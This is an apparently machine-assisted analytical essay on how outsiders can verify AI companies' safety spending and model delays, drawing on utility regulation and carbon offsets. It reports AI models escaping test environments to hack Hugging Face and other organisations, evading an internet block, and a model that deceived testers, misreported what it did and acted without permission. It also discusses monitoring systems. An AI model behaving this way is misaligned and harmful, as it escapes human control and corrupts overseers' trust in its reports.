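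In April 2015 the commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, the penalty consisted of $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in credits to customers, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other safety measures. Over half the money went to safety work, mostly investments on which PG&E could earn no profit.

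The penalty totaled about ten times the shortfall Overland had calculated. In the inspection game, a penalty of that size would deter a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of paying it. But the commission imposed it for safety violations after a disaster, not for underspending, so PG&E might have kept the whole saving if no pipe had burst.

### Counting the money and counting the work

The commission now asks for the comparison every year instead of waiting for an accident. PG&E's first spending reports date to 2011, according to CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. According to CPUC's *Decision Addressing Safety and Risk Management Issues Deferred to This Proceeding* (2015), consultants who reviewed PG&E's plans after the explosion recommended regular reports of this kind. A decision in December 2014 extended the reports to the state's other large utilities.

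Each report lists authorised and actual spending by programme. A utility must explain any difference above certain thresholds. For running costs, the threshold is $10 million, or $5 million if the difference is also more than 20 percent. Where work is counted in units, such as poles or miles of wire, the utility must also explain a difference of more than 20 percent in the number completed.

The units matter because a report that gives only spending doesn't show how much work was done. Suppose a utility has $100 million to replace 100 miles of pipe and spends $80 million. It may have found a cheaper way to replace all 100 miles, or it may have replaced only 80 miles at the expected price.

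Overspending is also ambiguous, because a company can spend more than planned and still do less work. The CPUC staff's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) covers a PG&E programme that replaces worn equipment on overhead power lines. PG&E spent $252 million on it, 74 percent more than the authorised $145 million, but each replacement cost $14,149 instead of $7,415. Dividing spending by unit cost suggests that PG&E apparently made about 17,800 replacements, 9 percent fewer than the 19,500 in the authorised plan.

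Totals can also hide shortfalls in individual programmes. In 2024 PG&E spent 15.4 percent more than authorised overall, but 27.3 percent less on running and maintaining its gas transmission and storage system. The CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, calculated that PG&E had underspent by $101 million over five years on a programme to replace ageing power lines. By the office's count, PG&E then went about $220 million over budget in 2024 on emergency replacements, which include lines that had already failed. The office argued that the underspending had led to the overspending. Cause is hard to prove here too, since storms also bring down lines. However, an independent monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles per year that its own standards called for.

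The reports depend heavily on how the company classifies its work. PG&E used the label "rescheduled" instead of "deferred", the label in the rules. If a utility spends less than 5 percent of the authorised amount on a programme, it must mark the programme as cancelled or deferred, or explain why not. PG&E applied this test to the whole four-year budget period, so a programme could be almost idle for a year without triggering it. The reviewers asked PG&E to apply the test every year. They also found errors in several tables, which PG&E corrected after the reviewers asked for more data.

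Reporting underspending does not stop a utility from profiting from it. For some programmes, regulators therefore use a one-way balancing account, which tracks what customers have paid for a particular purpose and what the utility has spent on it. The utility must return any unspent money and cannot charge customers more if it overspends. A two-way account also lets the utility recover reasonable extra costs. This suits work such as storm repairs, where a fixed limit might discourage a utility from doing enough.

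In the inspection game, a one-way account reduces *b*, the gain from skipping work, so a smaller penalty or a less frequent audit is enough to deter skipping. Larkfield could do something similar by placing its promised safety budget in a fund and giving whatever it had not spent by December to outside researchers. It would then save no money by skipping tests, though it might still skip them to launch sooner. It would also gain nothing by finding a cheaper way to run them, and would have a stronger motive to charge other work to the fund. A company trying to keep its promise could still leave money unspent because of a shortage of engineers or chips.

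Someone still has to check that the entries are genuine. CPUC auditors examine balancing accounts, and CPUC (2026) published an audit of PG&E's for 2024. But Ava Community Energy, a public agency that buys electricity for customers on PG&E's network, complains in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the commission does not regularly check whether utilities spent approved money as authorised. Ava warns that customers could pay for the same work twice or for work that never happens.

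No commission sets an authorised amount for an AI developer's voluntary safety pledge, so a dispute like the one between Overland and O'Loughlin would be even harder to settle. Counting units of work would help little with open-ended research. Even at PG&E, several departments, including nuclear generation and information technology, report no units because PG&E does not consider their work countable.

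### Selling what did not happen

A utility at least has an official forecast to serve as a baseline, but in the carbon offset market the seller often supplies one. A buyer such as an airline pays someone else to prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions and subtracts that tonne from its own total. Inspectors can measure a project's emissions, but the project earns credits for the difference between those and the emissions that would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe.

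Suppose a developer protects a forest and predicts that 2,000 hectares a year would otherwise disappear. Satellites show a loss of 500 hectares, so the developer sells credits for saving 1,500. If losses in similar unprotected forests suggest that this one would have lost only 600 hectares without protection, the project saved 100 hectares, and 14 out of 15 credits are worthless even if the satellite measurement is perfect. Neither party to the sale has much reason to object, because the developer wants to sell more credits and the buyer wants them cheap.

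In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021), Raphael Calel and three co-authors examined 1,350 wind farms in India. Under a United Nations scheme, a wind farm could sell carbon credits if it would not have been built without them. Some of the farms had gone ahead without credits. Calel and his co-authors reasoned that if investors had built a farm on a mediocre site without credits, investors would very likely have built a more profitable one without them too. By this test, at least 52 percent of the credits went to farms that would very likely have been built anyway.

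The method does not require asking wind developers about their intentions. It gives a minimum estimate of how many farms would have been built without credits, because some farms that pass might also have been built without them. A developer could object that the unsubsidised farm had an advantage missing from the data, such as a cheaper loan or an owner who wanted its own power supply. The comparison therefore depends on how well the data cover what makes a wind farm profitable.

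Thales West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, studied 26 forest projects in six countries. Developers had usually set their baselines by projecting past deforestation into the future. West and colleagues instead built a "synthetic control" for each project, a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the project area and match its deforestation before the project began. They used later deforestation in this mix as the baseline. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For 18 projects with enough information, about 6 percent of the 89 million credits expected by 2020 corresponded to real reductions.

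Verra, which certifies most such projects, replied that the comparison areas did not reflect local conditions. Edward Mitchard, who co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, led a more detailed rebuttal. He and his co-authors argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable forest data, which produced poor matches and unstable baselines, and had made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. The critics had a commercial interest, but others can check their objections, which concern data and arithmetic. If they are right, the true share could be well above 6 percent. Flaws in West and colleagues' estimate would not, however, make the developers' original baselines more reliable. Verra has since introduced a method under which individual developers no longer choose their own baselines.

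Larkfield could inflate its two-month delay in the same way, by deciding afterward when it would otherwise have released the model. Even a launch plan written beforehand could be too optimistic if the company already expected to claim credit for a delay. A synthetic control would work poorly because there are too few frontier developers and their models differ too much. Calel's approach may be more useful. If a rival with a similar model and similar spare capacity also took two months to launch its finished model, and never claimed to be holding it back, Larkfield's delay was probably ordinary preparation.

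## What AI companies' records show about safety spending

AI developers have no authorised amount for safety spending like PG&E's, so a verifier has to start from what the developer promised. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged a fifth of its compute to the work.

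### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it acquired later would not increase it. The pledge did not specify how much compute OpenAI would provide each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the team who said its members never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

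These readings require very different amounts of compute. Suppose Larkfield made the same pledge when it had 100,000 chips, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year.

| What the pledge might mean | Chip-hours in the first year | Chip-hours over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original fleet every year | 175 million | 701 million |
| 5% of the original fleet every year | 44 million | 175 million |
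| 1% of the original fleet for three years, then 17% | 9 million | 175 million |
| 20% of the whole fleet, if the fleet triples every year | 175 million | 7,008 million |

OpenAI's written pledge covered at most a fifth of its original fleet, though many people understood it to mean a fifth of the fleet as it grew. The difference is large because OpenAI grew so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If Larkfield's fleet of 100,000 chips grew at the same rate, it would have about 950,000 by the end of 2025. A fifth of the original fleet, 20,000 chips, would then be 2 percent of the total, so Larkfield could keep the most demanding version of the written pledge while the share it gave to safety shrank.

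"Secured" is also ambiguous because it could include chips on order. If it does, and Larkfield had another 100,000 chips on order when it made the pledge, each figure based on the original fleet would double.

OpenAI's announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. In one passage, OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated the compute "to this effort". In another, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

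### Refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the ten-month-old team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute. According to these sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

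All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted as a board member to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. The central claim also has support on the record. Jan Leike, the other leader, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent.

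In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI gave a different account. It said it had pledged at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It also said that it had always intended the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still honoring the pledge.

The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI did expect other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, which is a much narrower goal than "AI safety". The difference matters because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by emphasising tests of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Such testing counts as AI safety, but much of it may do little to help control superintelligent systems.

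Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends on how the promise is read. If OpenAI had to give the team 20 percent every year, it broke the promise in the first year. If it had to give 5 percent a year, the New Yorker's estimate suggests that it fell short of that too. If it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody can show a breach before July 2027. And if the compute could go to safety work anywhere in the company, a verifier would need a company-wide count and an agreed definition of safety, neither of which the pledge provided.

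The refused requests are easier to interpret than the percentage. They suggest that the team lacked the chips for some of the work it wanted to do, which would be a problem even if OpenAI had technically kept its pledge. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

### Anthropic's week in July

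Anthropic has made no comparable pledge that a verifier could hold it to, but in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, it estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. That total excludes the chips that serve customers. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The safety figure also excludes the compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

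Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, IT之家, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all report that 12 percent of the compute used for research carried out by AI systems went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that 12 percent of all research compute went to AI-driven research, whatever its purpose. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6 to 12 percent of compute went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

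The first description is the most likely. Four outlets agree on it, and "monitoring" is probably a loose summary, because Infobae reports that Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluation. If the description is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent of all research compute that went to safety. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety received 4 percent of the rest.

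One week may also be a poor guide to the year. Say Larkfield always uses 6 million chip-hours a week for safety research. In a week when it is training a large model, its research might use 100 million chip-hours in total, so safety's share is 6 percent. If the total falls to 50 million in a quiet week, the share doubles to 12 percent without any increase in safety research. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a company that chooses its own dates could.

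### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale covers a longer period and gives amounts in dollars. Tom's Hardware estimates from it that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or 66 percent of all spending on compute and infrastructure. A year earlier they took at least $1.20 billion. Most of the rest went to serving paying customers, and up to $640 million went to free access.

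The filing's main cost categories are the cost of serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research is not listed separately, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of chips between training, research and serving customers. An investor can therefore see what the company paid for compute but not how much of it went to safety.

Applying the July estimate of 6 percent to the filing's $5.93 billion gives roughly $360 million for safety research in the half-year, or 4 percent of everything Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. This assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it, and that an hour of safety research costs as much as any other hour. Either assumption could be far wrong. The $5.93 billion also comes from the accounts in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries much greater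 legal risk than in a blog post, the source of the 6 percent.

### Monitoring costs and staff numbers

After its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. In August 2026, it published a figure for the computing power this monitoring needs. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023. At that rate, a developer that monitored work using a tenth of its chips would need chips equal to 2 percent of its fleet for the monitoring.

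Monitoring also differs from safety research because it is a running cost of doing dangerous work more carefully, and rises and falls with the amount of that work. Anthropic left its safety classifiers out of its 6 percent figure, so that figure and OpenAI's may include few of the same expenses.

When the developers declined to say how many people they had working on safety, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the numbers. According to the 2026 column, republished by Mint, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent.

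The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague job titles, temporary research fellows and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It probably missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its number and that safety work was spread across its key teams.

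Anthropic's objection is reasonable but hard to check. If 1,000 of the other employees at the four companies spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 200 full-time staff, and the share would rise from about 3 percent to 5. A company could settle the question by publishing a count and explaining how it classified people. If it declines, that is only weak evidence that the number is embarrassing, since the company may never have made the count.

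### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Figure | Source | Period | What it counts | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Anthropic, in Soni | 13–20 July 2026 | Compute for work that mainly serves safety | Compute for AI research and development |
| About 12% | Anthropic, in Soni | 13–20 July 2026 | Compute for work that mainly serves safety | Compute for research carried out by AI |
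| About 20% | OpenAI, in Constantin | August 2026 | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute for the work it monitors |
| About 3% | Glass.ai, in Mint | 2026 | People working full time on safety | All employees of four companies |

It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic because 20 is more than three times 6. Even one company's compute can produce several different percentages. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of the disclosure they want companies to publish. Research that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of all compute, other research 4 percent and safeguard classifiers 4 percent, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research is all safety work, this company could truthfully report a safety share of:

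- 4 percent, if it counts only research and divides by all its compute
- 6 percent, if it counts only research and divides by research compute
- 8 percent, if it adds the classifiers and divides by all its compute
- 11 percent, if it adds the classifiers to both sides of the research figure

A company that wanted to look careful would choose 11, and a critic would choose 4.

How work that serves both safety and capability is classified matters as much as the denominator. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule is apparently looser, because it counts a project as capability work only if the project serves capability at least as much as safety.

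Larkfield might spend 4 units of a 100-unit research budget on pure safety research, 5 on work that mostly helps safety but also improves the product, 6 on work that helps both equally, and 85 on capability research. Its safety share would be 4 percent under Dean and Larsen's rule, 9 percent under Anthropic's, and 15 percent if it counted everything with some safety benefit. A company could report any of these figures without lying, and more accurate logs of chip use would not settle the disagreement.

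Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can reliably separate work that will improve capabilities from work that won't. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than the reverse. That makes sense for their purpose of slowing AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. But if the same rule were used for a safety spending target, a developer would get no credit for research that makes its product both safer and better, which may include some of the most valuable safety work.

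### Proposals for a minimum share

Despite these problems, several researchers want AI developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety. In 2024, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require companies to use perhaps 25 percent of their compute for safety research and 70 percent for serving outside customers, which would leave 5 percent for capability research.

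The two proposals would allow very different amounts of capability research. At a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for research, as Anthropic roughly did, a third of the research compute would be 22 percent of the total, close to the AI Futures Project's 25. The company could still use 44 percent for capability research, almost nine times what the AI Futures Project would allow. Under the AI Futures Project's split, safety would receive five-sixths of all research compute. Bengio and his co-authors also referred to budgets, which include salaries, so a company with many well-paid safety researchers and few chips could score higher on their measure than on one based on compute.

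Anthropic's July estimate of 6 percent is far below both. Counting its classifiers and mixed projects would raise that figure, but the research share would have to be more than five times as large to reach a third.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, so it suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they report as safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could check that the work was public without having to judge its purpose, and a company that had published nothing could hardly claim to have met the target for safety research.

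Researchers who study a company's real models may need code that the company does not want competitors to see, so a requirement to publish might push them toward less relevant experiments. The proposal allows some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors for more. It would also start with a spending minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability research. The government would raise the minimum only if the system seemed to be producing real safety research.

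A developer that had to publish its results could still fill its quota with worthless experiments. A company that needed to use up 10 million chip-hours by December could run the same test a thousand times and publish every result. Auditors would see that the compute was used and the results were public, even though readers would learn nothing new.

### The case against spending shares

A spending share measures only some kinds of effort, and it doesn't measure results. A share of compute undercounts research that needs few chips, and a headcount doesn't show how important a small team's work is. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint cites the fact that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour as a sign that Anthropic invests little in safety. But the columnist also reports that a core team of about a dozen people, roughly 0.3 percent of a workforce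 of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning research on protein structure.

Safety's share of research compute can also fall while safety work grows. If Anthropic's share had dropped from 10 percent in early 2025 to 6 percent in early 2026, its spending on safety research would still have roughly tripled, because its total research compute grew about fivefold. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the extra capability research produced. If stronger models need proportionally more safety research, the share matters most and the drop would be bad news. But if a given safety problem costs about the same to solve at any company, the absolute amount matters more, and a large developer can manage with a smaller share.

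Some of the most important precautions do not appear as safety spending. A developer might choose a type of model whose reasoning people can read, even though it needs far more compute to reach the same ability. Its accounts would list the extra compute as ordinary training, so its safety share would fall. The AI Futures Project considers fixed safety shares inferior to a well-run system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, partly because that system would reward choices like this one. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that assessments are more subjective than a count of chip-hours.

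The main argument for counting compute is that it is easier to check than the alternatives. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is plausible for total compute, and auditors may be able to sort much of it by purpose. But a quota would give companies more reason to relabel other work as safety work, and a figure that Anthropic published voluntarily could become much less informative once a fine depended on it.

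Shares are most useful for following one company over time. If Larkfield reported its safety compute every two weeks, using the same definition and denominator, a drop from 9 percent to 4 percent in the months before a launch would call for an explanation, whatever the right level was. It could also publish how much compute its safety teams requested and how much they received. Researchers could inflate their requests, but if a company refused most requests while reporting a large safety share, its board would have reason to ask who was using the compute reported as safety.

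## What AI companies' records show about withheld models and delayed training

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, but they often tell the public when they withhold a model or delay training. Since 2019, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each kept a model from some or all users, citing the risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also interrupted or postponed training. Most of these decisions were voluntary, so a verifier has no broken promise to look for. The verifier still needs to know whether the delay was real, how much longer it lasted than an ordinary launch would have taken, and why the company chose it.

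### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of Anthropic, treats GPT-2 as the first in a long series of models that their makers called too dangerous. It notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built GPT-2.

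Anyone could confirm that OpenAI delayed releasing the model files by checking whether they were on the internet. A shortage of chips cannot explain the delay, since people who download a model run it on their own machines. But OpenAI sold no products at the time and lost no sales by waiting, so a company that only wanted attention could have delayed just as easily.

Outsiders know less about the first Claude, which Anthropic says it held back in 2022. It had no public launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long it was delayed. Anthropic then opened access gradually. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that only users approved by Anthropic could use the first Claude, while Claude 2, released that July, was open to the general public. A young company with few chips might have limited access in the same way even if it wasn't worried about a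 race.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it too dangerous for public release, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected partners the model first so they could repair their systems. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with guardrails.

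Nothing obliged Anthropic to wait. In February it had replaced its safety policy with a nonbinding one. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic promises under the new policy to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

In October, Amodei defended withholding Mythos in a long reply to a critic on X, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By his account, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In return, many companies secured their systems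 before such models became widely available.

Nobody disputes that the public could not buy Mythos in April and May. Outsiders have only Amodei's word for the period from February to April, so they can confirm about half of the four months. It is also unclear how finished the model was in February. If Anthropic would normally take two months to test a new model and make it fast enough to sell, caution explains only the other two. Tech Trenches also points out that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction did not keep everyone out.

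### Whether Anthropic lacked the chips

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that customers wanted more compute than it had. Mythos may also have needed unusually many chips per answer, since Stratechery suspects that Fable is the first of a new generation of base models. Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX in May, between the restricted and general releases. The new cyber safeguards arrived in the same period, so the June launch date is about equally likely under either explanation.

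Other facts suggest that Anthropic had some choice. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 Claude subscription bought as much as $8,000 worth of use. Few subscribers would have used that much, but a company that badly needed chips could have cut these allowances and sold the capacity to Mythos customers. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but even that much money cannot produce a working data centre in a few weeks.

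What happened to Mythos after June is better evidence. If Fable is Mythos with guardrails, both should need roughly the same number of chips to answer a question. Yet Anthropic sold Fable to the public and kept Mythos for approved organisations. It did so again on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. A chip shortage is a poor explanation for treating such similar models differently. Worry about misuse and a wish to avoid further trouble with the US government are both better explanations.

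It is still unclear why Anthropic waited in April and May, though its capacity forecasts from the spring and a list of the customers it turned down might show the reason. Whatever the reason, a capacity shortage would have meant that Anthropic gave up less by waiting than Amodei suggests. Even thezvi, who accepts that several of Anthropic's safety decisions were costly, thinks other considerations forced some of them in ways the public could not easily see.

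### Danger as publicity

Critics also accuse Anthropic of using danger to advertise its models, though a warning can be both true and good for business. Stratechery's author has some sympathy for the critics because Anthropic released Fable only two months after calling Mythos too dangerous. But the author also found that Fable made the best older models feel "small and dumb", and so could accept that a cautious launch was justified.

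Tech Trenches bases its case on the observation that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to a product launch or a financing event, but says it cannot prove that anyone timed them. This pattern is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it looks, because it could often arise by chance. If a company has ten such events spread evenly over a year, 210 of the 365 days fall within ten days of one, so warnings issued at random would land that close to an event more than half the time.

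A better test of the publicity charge is whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. The general release in June produced some evidence, but both sides can use it. Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around Fable's guardrails), and the US government, which evidently thought the danger was real, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. But according to thezvi in *AI #173*, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and the demonstration found weaknesses that older models could identify just as easily. If so, the episode revealed little about what Mythos could do that other models could not.

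The June release showed that the model was finished by then and that Anthropic did not mean to keep the technology to itself, but it could not show whether the partners had needed two months to repair their software or whether Anthropic would have launched earlier with more chips.

Anthropic also limited Fable at launch in a way that customers could not have noticed. Stratechery quotes a launch document in which Anthropic said it would quietly make the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, though the measure would also have hampered competitors. Without the launch document, a customer who got a poor answer would probably have assumed that the model was bad at the task. Anthropic later changed the rule so that such requests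 go to an older model and the customer is notified.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own had hacked three organisations. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic revealed a similar pause at the start of September, after most of the work had resumed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions only a pause in the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a method in which models learn by trial and error to earn a reward.

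A verifier needs to know how much training stopped, because a company that pauses a tenth of its training tasks can truthfully announce that it paused some training, and readers may assume that all of it stopped. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, overstated OpenAI's pause by describing it as a pause of a few weeks in the company's biggest training run.

The companies' motive is better supported here than in most of the other cases. Hugging Face had detected the break-in before OpenAI disclosed its part in it, so an outsider does not have to take OpenAI's word that it had reason to worry. Even so, a serious incident gives a company several reasons to stop, including fear of lawsuits and regulators. Only the company's own records could show which tasks it stopped and when it restarted them.

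In another incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, tests and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". OpenAI's pause was neither predictable nor verifiable, since it began after an accident and the company chose when to end it.

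### OpenAI's Astra models

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so they could fix their vulnerabilities. A company that was only short of chips might also have started with businesses, because they are good customers. However, OpenAI hardly claimed to be withholding the model, and its own page describes Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

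OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model is apparently also more likely to exceed its instructions.

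This explanation is unusually specific and rather embarrassing. A company seeking publicity would more naturally call its model too powerful than untruthful about its own work, especially just before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI's chief executive had joined calls for slower development that same month, so the company had some reason to want to look careful.

It is harder to rule out that the model wasn't ready. An assistant that goes beyond its instructions and then misdescribes what it did is a bad product as well as unsafe, so a company with no interest in safety might also have sent it back for more work. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. If that was largely the same model after repairs, OpenAI delayed a release by several weeks to fix a fault, as software companies often do. If OpenAI abandoned a finished model that customers would have liked,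 it gave up more. The company could help outsiders judge by publishing the results of the same tests on GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2, along with the passing score and when it set that score.

### Google's restricted models

Google had withheld a more specialised model in July. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that only governments and trusted partners could use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs flaws in software. Google did not publish its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release. It was already using the model on the code of Chrome, Android and YouTube.

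On 30 September Google announced its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google said that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" and that it wanted feedback from testers before a wider launch, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. News reports said that Google was withholding the model, but the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described it as "rolling out soon". Thirteen days later Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu.

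A thirteen-day gap between announcing a product and selling it is common even when there is no safety concern. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that the launch followed months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, and that Google had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, so some of the thirteen days may have gone to finishing the product.

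A chip shortage is less likely. Google launched Argon at a reduced price that was to double after 30 November, and a company that cannot serve its customers has little reason to attract more with a discount. Nothing in the public record suggests that Google had a shortage in September that ended by mid-October, though one is possible.

After Argon's general launch, Google still let only vetted defenders use the version without the guardrails that block help with cyberattacks. As with Mythos and Fable, this lasting restriction is better evidence of concern about misuse than the short delay is, because Google plainly had the chips to serve Argon and could probably have found buyers for the unguarded version.

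### The six-week delay

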